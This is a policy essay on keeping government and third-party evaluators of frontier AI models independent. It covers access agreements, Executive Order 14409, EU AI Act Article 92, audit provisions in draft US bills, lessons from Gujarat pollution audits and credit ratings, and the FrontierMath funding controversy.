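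Google's memorandum mentions conflicts of interest only in connection with future procurement. Both sides state that they don't intend to do anything that would create such a conflict, and that signing gives Google no advantage in bidding. These statements protect Google's competitors, but they don't address the position of a tester whose department is already a satisfied Google customer.

Putting testing and public contracts in one document may help the British government get access to models, because a company that wants to sell to the government may hesitate to refuse its testers. However, to use this leverage, a minister would have to threaten to drop a product that public services might already depend on.

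### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 President Trump created a second route to unreleased models, one that relies mainly on security agencies. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, directed officials to design secret tests of models' cyber skills. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and protects codes for the US government, decides which models are skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models".

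Under the order, the developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned limited release to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together, with the aim of helping organisations such as power companies defend themselves. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

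Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still comply with the order. The order also covers only cyber skills. A model that was poor at hacking but excellent at designing biological viruses could fall outside it, and testers would then have to rely on CAISI's own agreements for access. The order doesn't name CAISI, though it requires the agencies in charge to consult NIST's director, among other officials.

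The order protects developers' confidential information and intellectual property, but it does not commit the government to publishing a report. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the test measures or the start date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). It still had not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

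The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the head of the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with nobody outside the agency to catch a mistake. The federation proposes that research centres that already work for the Defense Department, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres don't rely on developers' money because contracts with their government sponsors restrict outside work. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because companies currently can't tell whether they qualify.

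Access under this order is less voluntary than it looks. Ten days after Trump signed it, the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic took both offline. Two weeks later, the administration allowed a limited release of Mythos 5, and OpenAI announced that only customers the administration had approved could use GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said it hoped this process would not "become the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

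The American centre still cannot compel anyone, but a developer that refuses it a model must now consider what other US agencies might do to the developer's next release. UK AISI has no comparable leverage over American companies, and the power of those US agencies has been used against it.

### Developers that withheld or delayed models

British testers have previously had trouble getting access to models. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed to government testing, but in April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not yet given the British institute a model before release. In 2025 Google told Time that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it. Access then improved enough that a lack of it was news in September 2026.

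Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of partners on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. Kelly reported that similar American organisations got access. Three weeks later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them (covered in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official explained that OpenAI and Anthropic were "American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. The government wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models.

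That is a reasonable aim, but it could leave British testers with no time before release. If a developer gives the American government the full 30 days and then releases its model immediately, UK AISI gets the model on the same day as the public.

The administration reversed its decision in October, according to a Reuters story based on a Telegraph report (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had reportedly lobbied for the change. Narayan was "very confident" that UK AISI could test the latest models, but did not call the deal permanent. He told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (quoted in Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

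The reported reversal came about six weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1. Britain had a well-funded institute, long relationships with both companies and signed memoranda, but these did not get it the model. UK AISI depends on the developers' home government, as well as the developers, for access.

Nobody has publicly documented a developer punishing UK AISI or the American centre for a harsh report by withholding its next model, though people who worry about voluntary testing often imagine this kind of refusal. The September episode was not such a case, because the White House made the same request to two rival companies. After UK AISI published its unflattering study of GPT-6 Astra that month, it still tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off.

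The director of an evaluation body may soften a report for fear of losing access to a developer's models, even if the developer would not have retaliated, and outsiders would see only the softer report. Suppose a body tests four models a year from each of three developers, and its director thinks a harsh report carries a one in four chance of losing a year's access to one of them. The expected loss is one model out of 12, so most directors would probably publish. The decision is harder if that developer makes the only model that can break into a well-defended network, because without access the government could not test the model that poses the threat it most wants to understand.

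A developer can also make testing less useful without refusing access. It might deliver the model a week late, leave some safeguards on, or hide the model's internal reasoning. Because the usual terms are secret, nobody outside could tell that access had worsened. Evaluation bodies could make this visible by stating in each report which version they tested, when they tested it, and what kind of access they had.

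### The European Union's legal right to a model

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model without relying on the provider's goodwill. The office may do so to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union, or to check whether the provider is following the law when the documents the office has already demanded are insufficient. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission may appoint independent experts and request access through an API (a standard software interface) or other technical means, including source code.

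A request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the possible fines for refusing. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue could therefore be fined up to $1.2 billion.

The EU settles through published rules much of what Britain and the United States settle in private. The Commission's detailed rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They cover how providers must grant access, how the Commission selects experts and how it protects confidential information. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* described an earlier draft that would let the Commission specify access to weights, source code and the computers that host a model. LexisNexis'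 *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* adds that the draft required timely access and set criteria for the experts' independence.

Article 92 is better suited to testing released models than to catching dangers before release, because the Act's duties fall on companies that put a model on the EU market. The AI Office must also justify its request and first consult a board of national representatives. These requirements are a sensible check on a regulator, but they make Article 92 poorly suited to routine tests in the last weeks before a launch.

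A developer could respond to an unwelcome demand for access by keeping a new model out of Europe. It could also receive contradictory orders. If the US government forbade Anthropic to share a model with foreigners while the EU demanded access to it, Anthropic would probably obey the one that could shut it down. The EU's power to demand access is also new, so there is little evidence yet of how companies respond to it.

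### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for laws requiring risk assessments and outside testing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The laws would also place evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training.

Evaluators who work inside a company don't have to wait for it to deliver a model. They could watch a model's abilities grow during training, see how staff use it before release, and notice if the version sent for outside testing differs from the one the company is about to sell. Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission access to a model for a particular evaluation, but evaluators inside the company could discover that an evaluation is needed.

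The cost would be modest for most governments. Four evaluators at each of five developers, at $250,000 a person, would cost $5 million a year. That is half of CAISI's 2026 budget, but less than a tenth of UK AISI's.

Stationing evaluators inside a company also creates a risk of capture. Nuclear regulators and bank supervisors have used resident inspectors for decades, and the record in banking is discouraging. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision of large banks, at the New York Fed's request. He found that supervisors had been too deferential to the banks and so had followed up problems less aggressively. America's nuclear regulator limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant, partly to prevent capture.

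AI evaluators would need similar limits and a government salary. They would also need to stay in contact with outside colleagues who have never met the developer's staff. An evaluator who eats lunch with the same engineers every day may well find more flaws than an outsider, but also be more willing to accept the engineers' explanations for them.

Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that would house these evaluators, so his support deserves some scrutiny. A law that applied to every leading developer would also hold back Anthropic's rivals, and large companies can absorb the cost of inspections more easily than small ones. This conflict of interest is a reason to let someone else write the rules on where evaluators may go and what they may report, though it doesn't make the proposal bad.

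The voluntary pact that Trump signed with the industry in September does much less. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as the six company signatories. Microsoft, which signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, is not on the list.

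### The confidentiality clause in the draft Act

Section 5304(d) of the Great American AI Act, a U.S. House of Representatives draft, would protect information that developers share with the American centre. Nobody could obtain it through a freedom of information request, and the centre could not make it public without the consent of the organisation that provided it. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the activity it concerns. The protection would cover companies and nonprofits that have shown they can build or evaluate advanced AI.

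There is a good case for some protection, because testing is voluntary and a developer that expected regulators to use its disclosures against it would disclose less. In American aviation, pilots can similarly report their own mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally can't use those reports to punish them. But NASA removes the names and publishes many of the reports, and the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The draft clause has no exceptions of either kind.

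The ban on publication could cover much more than trade secrets. A test score is the centre's own work, so in principle the centre could publish it. But the centre could get the score only by using a model the company had provided, and a useful report would describe the model's version, safeguards and perhaps internal reasoning. A cautious government lawyer would ask for the company's consent before the centre published any of this.

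The centre would not need consent for a model it could download, such as Kimi K3. Congress would therefore make it easier to publish bad news about Chinese open-weight models than about unreleased American ones. The centre's recent published assessments already show this imbalance, even without a law.

If a developer told the centre that its new model had helped a tester plan an attack on a water system, California could not use that disclosure to order a fix. The state could still act if it discovered the danger independently, but the developer might argue in court that the state's investigators had learned about it from the centre. Lawyers might therefore advise a company to send its worst findings to the centre first.

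The clause could also conflict with the centre's role under the draft, which is to refer problems found in private audits to the attorney general for enforcement. The ban on regulatory use might prevent a referral if the developer had submitted the audit report, but if the auditor had submitted it, the ban would protect the auditor's activities and leave the developer open to enforcement.

A large developer would also have to publish its own risk assessments when it released a model, and could face fines for knowingly misleading the public. The centre might have test results that proved a published assessment false but be unable to release them. Its director could still warn the National Security Council, so the government would know more than the people using the model.

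Congress could limit the clause to protecting trade secrets, security details and unfixed flaws, state that the centre owns its test results, and let agencies act on evidence of serious danger. Developers could then no longer block unfavourable findings, but the clause would still protect secrets that competitors could use.

### Whether a body without legal powers is harder to capture

Companies have less reason to capture an evaluation body if it leaves regulation to other agencies, as Araujo and colleagues advise. But they still have a stake in what it finds. A reassuring report from UK AISI can help a company win customers. Under Executive Order 14409, a finding about a model's cyber skills can determine whether the government asks to see the model before anyone else does.

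Legal powers offer no protection from capture either. The Office of Thrift Supervision had them and still went easy on Washington Mutual.

The stronger objection to a body without powers is that it can only ask for what it needs. When UK AISI lost access in September, it could not impose a fine or set a deadline, and a minister had to lobby a foreign government. A company that can decline to cooperate doesn't need to capture the body. Defenders of the voluntary approach could point out that the minister succeeded, but most evaluation bodies belong to governments with less influence in Washington than Britain's.

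The argument is easier to settle if lawmakers separate the power to obtain a model for testing from the power to stop its release, which people usually discuss together. Most of what a company could gain by capturing a regulator comes from decisions about release, which can be worth billions. A body that can only test has fewer favours to hand out, especially if every developer above a certain size must provide the same access for the same number of days. Congress or Parliament could give an evaluation body the right to test and leave decisions about release to another agency or to nobody.

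Compulsory access might make developers less helpful. A company's engineers know how to get the best performance from its model, and a company that resented the test could provide the model without any advice. An evaluator who uses a model badly will underestimate its capabilities. A legal right to access would therefore work best as a fallback. Most tests would be run under voluntary agreements, and a company that refused would face a deadline and a fine.

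A British access law might not have given UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 in September. Anthropic would have had to weigh a legal duty in Britain against a request from the White House, which had shown in June that it could take Anthropic's models off the market. For models built abroad, Britain also needs a written agreement with Washington that sets a date when UK AISI can start testing, whether or not the Americans have finished their own tests.

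## Rules that keep payment from shaping results

A legal right of access lets evaluators test a model, but it doesn't limit the influence of whoever pays them. CAISI and UK AISI get most of their money from taxes. Two proposals in Congress would also have private auditors check the largest developers, and the developers would probably pay them. The best evidence on how to handle that conflict of interest comes from factories in western India.

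### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, well below the cost of taking all the measurements, so auditors were probably making some of them up.

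Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them into a reformed system for two years. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
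- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to do the work properly.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

The colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system and found that 59% exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Auditors had falsely reported that only 7% of those plants did. They most often reported readings just below the limit, which made a plant look legal without looking suspiciously clean.

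| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors | Colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old system | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the reform | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The reform cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the reform did not work just by attracting better auditors.

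Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping those readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is because the regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for slightly exceeding a limit, but did so in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

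The researchers introduced the reform as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but every auditor in the reformed system got it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor could pocket the higher fee or share it with the plant if there were no repeat readings, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in customers if auditors weren't assigned at random.

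### What carries over to AI testing

AI auditors would face the same incentives as auditors under Gujarat's old system. An auditor that wants a developer's business next year has a reason to please that developer this year, even if the government has certified the auditor. Auditors in Gujarat lied despite licensing, limits on repeat business and penalties for lying.

Repeating a test is harder with AI models because two honest testers can get different results from the same model, whereas two people who measure the same chimney properly should get similar readings. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task one time in ten. If an auditor and a checker each make ten attempts, there is a 23% chance that the auditor will see no successes and the checker will see at least one. A regulator that punished auditors for every such mismatch would punish many who had done honest work.

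Comparing results on many tasks solves that problem. In about 11 of 50 such tasks, an honest auditor would miss an ability that the checker found, and in about 11 others the reverse would happen. Nearly all of a lenient auditor's mismatches would favour the developer.

An AI auditor can also produce a misleading result without lying. It can use fewer tokens, write clumsy instructions for the model, or stop once the results look reassuring. An auditor that stopped every attempt at The Last Ones after 10 million tokens could truthfully report that no model had finished it. The checker therefore needs a larger token budget than the auditor, and the developer has to keep the tested version of the model available.

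CAISSI could check the audits by repeating some of them. If five developers each had two audits a year, repeating one in five would mean two repeats a year. At the illustrative budget's figure of $150,000 per model, the tokens would cost $300,000.

An accuracy bonus would be riskier. In Gujarat, the colleges' readings were accurate enough to base an auditor's pay on. Someone checking an audit of an AI model may miss the same ability that the auditor missed, and a bonus for agreeing with the checker would discourage auditors from reporting unusual findings.

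AI auditors are also scarce. In the first year of the experiment, 42 firms audited plants in the sample, while very few organisations can test a frontier model. Random assignment still helps with only two auditors, because a developer that can't choose between them can't reward leniency with more business. But a regulator with only two auditors will hesitate to ban either of them.

Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. CAISI has no such power, so an honest report on an AI model may change nothing unless another agency acts on it or the public can read it.

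### Credit ratings before 2008

Gujarat's auditors were small firms competing on price. A few large, well-known firms might behave better, because each would have more to lose from a scandal. The American credit rating industry is a test of that idea.

Rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Three firms, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, dominate the business. They sold their ratings to investors until around 1970, when they began charging the companies that issued the bonds. By the 2000s, a bank that wanted to sell securities backed by home loans could ask several agencies for their likely rating and hire the most generous. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crash for Congress, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

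Those failures don't prove that payment caused the bad ratings. The agencies blamed their forecasts of house prices, and many investors who earned nothing from ratings misjudged house prices too. Ratings of ordinary company bonds held up much better under the same payment system. Charging investors instead might not have produced stricter ratings, because rules on banks and insurers made highly rated bonds more convenient to own.

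Other evidence points more directly to payment. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds. Moody's started charging issuers a few years before Standard & Poor's did, and during those years it gave the bonds higher ratings. After Standard & Poor's also started charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match. The study doesn't show which ratings were more accurate.

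Duflo and colleagues cite two more studies. One compared an agency that charged issuers with one that charged investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. The other found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored complex securities after their sale judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with customers.

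The mortgage boom had many causes, and payment by issuers was probably one of them. All three agencies had valuable reputations, but this did not protect their ratings.

The reforms that followed did not change the most important part of the arrangement, which is that issuers still choose who rates them. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge upfront, so that an agency would earn something even if the bank then hired a rival. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have an independent board assign agencies to certain securities, but the final law replaced that with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up the board.

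### The rules and what each one prevents

A government that hires, licenses or runs evaluators can choose from at least eight rules.

| Rule | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled payment: developers pay a common fund, which pays the evaluator a fixed price | A developer withholding or cutting the fee after a bad result | The developer can still choose a friendlier evaluator |
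| Assignment by a third party | Shopping for a lenient evaluator | Whoever makes the assignments may be biased |
| Ban on owning shares in developers | Evaluators profiting from a good result | Staff may hope for a job at the developer |
| Recusal: staff with a tie to a developer stay out of its tests | A former colleague or relative judging the work | A small body may have nobody else qualified |
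| Cooling-off period before taking a job at a developer | Going easy on a future employer | Good candidates may refuse the evaluator's job |
| Disclosure of free tokens, compute and staff | Readers mistaking a sponsored test for an independent one | The gift can still influence the test |
| Publication rights agreed before testing | A developer burying a result it dislikes | The evaluator may choose not to publish |
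| No developer veto over the text | A developer rewriting the conclusions | Developers can stretch their right to remove secrets |

Pooled payment and government assignment of auditors work best together. If developers pay into a shared fund but choose their own auditors, a developer can't withhold payment after a harsh report, but it can hire a different auditor the next year. If the government assigns auditors but lets each developer negotiate the price with its auditor, the developer can offer too little to pay for a thorough test.

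A ban on owning shares in AI developers should cover the evaluator's close family, investment funds that hold a large stake in one developer, and promises of future shares. The ban is easy to follow when a person can sell their shares, as Ian Hogarth agreed to do.

Disclosure is the easiest rule to adopt, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. Those who had to disclose this inflated their advice more than those who did not, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. An evaluation body should publish a list of the free tokens it receives, but it would be better to pay for them.

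An evaluator should settle publication rights before anyone knows the result, because drug trials show that companies can mislead doctors through selective publication even without corrupting any measurements. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues checked how journals reported 74 trials registered with the FDA. Journals published 37 of the 38 trials that the agency considered positive. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective.

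To keep reports from going unpublished, an AI evaluation body can publish a short notice before each test with the developer's name, the risk under study and the date by which a report will appear. If the model is secret, the body can give the notice to an outside auditor and publish it after the model's release. Readers could then compare the notices with the published reports and see which reports are missing.

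### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

FrontierMath shows what can happen without some of these rules, even when the people involved seem to have meant well. Epoch AI announced this set of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%, when earlier models had scored less than 2%. The same day, the public learned from a revised version of Epoch's paper that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

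OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for a "holdout" set that Epoch was keeping back to check scores independently. That set was unfinished when OpenAI announced its FrontierMath result, so nobody outside the company could yet confirm the result.

Epoch's contract limited what it could say about the funding. Most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems believed only Epoch would use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train its models on the problems, as Epoch acknowledged in a reply to the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. An OpenAI researcher said the company had not used the problems to guide the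 development of o3.

There is no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, but a company that can read a test's answers can't prove that it didn't use them. Even without training on the problems, OpenAI's engineers could have used them to decide which version of a model to keep.

Afterwards, Epoch published the main terms of the deal and apologised to the mathematicians, saying it should have made openness with them a non-negotiable condition of the contract. It also went ahead with the holdout set, and the agreement left it free to test any model and publish the results. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3 and got a score of about 10%. The lower score shows why buyers need a score from someone other than the seller, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's December score was false. OpenAI had tested a different version, and had probably used more computing power and a different selection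 of problems.

OpenAI kept ownership of the problems. Epoch could have avoided most of the trouble with three changes to the contract: permission to name the funder from the first day, a written ban on using the problems in development, and a holdout set finished before OpenAI saw anything. OpenAI would have given up very little by agreeing to these terms, so a refusal would have been a useful warning to Epoch.

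### How METR pays for its work

The nonprofit METR relies on donations and does not sell its evaluations. It has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR says it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and that it discloses any remaining ones in its reports on those companies.

According to *Why donate?*, METR also cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, described a looser, apparently earlier rule in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*. METR was open to money from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

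The stricter rule matters because many employees of AI companies own shares in them. An engineer with $20 million in Anthropic shares who gives METR $1 million has a personal interest in METR's next report on Anthropic, even if the company knows nothing about the gift. Former employees and early investors may own just as much, so an evaluator that copies METR's rule should extend it to them.

Refusing these donations is expensive because people who work at AI companies are unusually rich and unusually worried about AI, which makes them natural donors to an organisation like METR. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited recruitment to some extent, especially given the salaries AI companies offer.

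METR does accept access and tokens from the companies it tests. Barnes acknowledged that this creates conflicting incentives, and added that several companies gave METR continuing free access for research even when it was not evaluating a particular model. A company that withdrew this access would interrupt research unrelated to its own models. METR could use donations to pay for access to released models, but it would still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased one. In 2025, OpenAI used its control over such access to require approval of METR's report on GPT-5.

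Donors can bias an evaluator too. Someone who gives money because they fear AI may be more impressed by an alarming report than by a dull one. An evaluator can reduce this bias by having many donors and by publishing tests in which nothing dangerous happened.

Donations suit a research group that chooses its own projects, but they are a poor way to pay for compulsory audits because the number of audits would depend on how much people gave that year.

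### Section 112 of the draft Great American AI Act

Section 112 of the Great American AI Act, the U.S. House of Representatives draft of June 2026, would create the compulsory audits. Each large developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by CAISSI. The IVO would check whether the developer was following the law and its own safety framework, and whether that framework was good enough. It would report to CAISSI's director at least every six months.

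The draft leaves most of the independence rules to the director. Those rules would have to cover conflicts of interest and require IVOs to report their sources of funding and revenue and audit their own staff and leaders, all "to ensure adequate independence from the artificial intelligence industry". An applicant would have to demonstrate that independence to get a licence and would lose the licence if something later compromised it. A senior person at the IVO would also sign each report to certify that the IVO had no conflicts of interest under the director's definition.

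Section 112 does not mention who pays the IVO, how to set the price, whether its staff may own shares in developers, or how long they must wait before joining one. The developer picks the auditor and would presumably pay it. An organisation that must be independent of the AI industry would then get its income from the largest companies in that industry.

Suppose an IVO has two customers, each paying $5 million a year. If one leaves, the IVO loses half its income, a far larger fraction than Washington Mutual supplied to its regulator. Even strict rules from the director on shareholdings and future jobs would not solve this problem, because it comes from the developer's right to choose its IVO.

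The draft also removes one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful. If a model that an IVO had checked caused a catastrophe, nobody could sue the IVO unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, and the victim would need clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, because no auditor could pay for a catastrophe and few would take the job if they were liable for one. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper that argues for outside audits of AI companies, lists clear liability rules among the conditions for those audits to work. The draft's immunity rule is clear, but it leaves loss of the licence as the main threat to a careless IVO.

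That threat could be strong, because the director would have to revoke an IVO's licence if they found that the models it verified had failed to keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. But the draft makes no exception for an IVO that had spotted the problem and warned the developer. An IVO that expects to lose its licence either way has less reason to look for problems.

The most useful tool in section 112 is the director's power to order extra audits, including ones to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. The director could use it to repeat one audit in five, chosen at random and without warning, as the colleges' visits did in Gujarat. But the section as drafted would have the developer obtain the extra audit, apparently from an IVO of its choice. The director should choose the second auditor or have CAISSI repeat the tests itself.

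### Who pays under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced in July, splits the work into two audits with different rules.

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years |
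| What the auditor checks | Whether the developer followed its own safety framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
| Who pays | The developer may, but not according to the result | No clause |
| Financial interests | Neither side may have one in the other | Left to regulations |
| Who gets the report first | The developer | The developer and the Commerce Department together |

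So the bill sets payment rules for the easier audit but not for the harder one. Checking whether a company did what it promised mostly means comparing documents with events. Deciding whether its safeguards are good enough takes far more judgement, which makes it easier for an auditor to be lenient and harder for anyone to prove it.

The ban on paying for results would stop a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but not from hiring a different auditor the following year. The ban on financial interests applies to the audit firm and the developer. For individual auditors, the bill requires the report to list any conflicts of interest but does not forbid them to own shares.

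Developers would have strong reasons to prefer a lenient IVO. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model. A suspension could cost the developer billions of dollars, far more than any auditor's fee.

The bill improves on the June draft in a few ways. An IVO would send its assessment to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not delay a bad one. An IVO could keep its licence if it had found a problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. And the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry.

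The rules on publication are weaker. The developer, not the IVO, would publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could object that the developer had redacted too much, and the under secretary for AI security would have 30 days to review the objection. The developer could still write a summary that makes a worrying report sound reassuring. Congress could fix this by having the IVO write the summary.

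OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, announced this in September at a meeting with lawmakers in Washington. OpenAI had not backed a federal requirement for outside audits before. It deserves some credit, because the audits would cost it money and might embarrass it. But it would be endorsing a system in which it chooses its own auditor, so support for letting someone else choose would be better evidence of its commitment.

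### The clearinghouse proposal

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a new federal clearinghouse that would accredit audit firms, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, use the money to support auditors, and assign an auditor to each audit. This would apply two of the main parts of the Gujarat reform, pooled payment and outside assignment, to AI.

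The proposal goes further than the accounting system it cites as a model. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them, but the companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no audit market that worked otherwise, so the clearinghouse would have little precedent outside an experiment.

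The weakest part of the clearinghouse plan is the opt-in fee. A company that disliked its assigned auditor could leave, and the clearinghouse would lose the money, which gives it a reason to assign lenient auditors to its biggest payers. In Gujarat, a plant in the reformed system could not go back to the old one. Congress could also prevent companies from leaving by combining the two plans. The FRONTIER Act would require the audit, and the clearinghouse would choose the auditor and pay it from compulsory fees.

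Political pressure could be another problem. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and that private auditors under federal oversight could fill the gap. But a White House that can pressure CAISI could also pressure a federal clearinghouse. Assigning auditors by lottery would help, because an official would have to rig a public draw to give a favoured company an easy auditor.

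A pure lottery would waste some expertise, because an auditor may need months to learn how a developer's systems work and would have to start again every year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive. A three-year assignment that the developer can neither end nor renew would let an auditor use what it had learned without giving it a reason to seek the developer's favour.

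The clearinghouse would also need enough auditors to draw from. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for rapid growth in their number. Suppose there are four accredited firms, and a ban on shares and recent employment rules out two of them for OpenAI. The lottery would then choose between the other two, and OpenAI could prepare for both. That is still much better than letting OpenAI choose. The greater danger is that the clearinghouse couldn't expel a bad auditor because too few would remain, so it should spend some of its early fees on training new firms before it needs to replace one.

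## Checking whether an evaluation body is independent in practice

An evaluation body can have good rules on payment and shareholdings and still go easy on a developer. Auditors, legislators and journalists can't see why an official softened a sentence in a report, but they can track what the body buys, which models it tests, what it publishes and where its staff go when they leave.

### What to measure

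| Measure | Where to find it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Largest supplier's share of the budget and of compute | Accounts, invoices, and logs of GPU-hours and tokens, with free use valued at list price | The supplier was cheapest, and the body could switch in a week |
| Share of tests that need a developer's permission | The year's test plan and the access agreements | The most worrying models are unreleased, so a good plan needs permission often |
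| Days between finishing a test and publishing | Test logs and publication dates | The developer needed time to fix a flaw |
| Share of reports with adverse findings | All reports, including unpublished ones | The models were safer that year |
| Changes after a company or minister saw the draft | Dated drafts and reviewers' comments | The reviewer corrected a mistake or removed a real secret |
| Staff who come from developers or leave for them | Personnel records and disclosure forms | Few other employers need the same skills |

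The shares of supplies and of tests measure dependence. The other measures can indicate capture, but a conflict of interest could produce the same pattern.

Budget and compute need separate figures. In the illustrative budget, one cloud company could supply every GPU-hour the evaluation body used and still receive less than 1% of the body's money.

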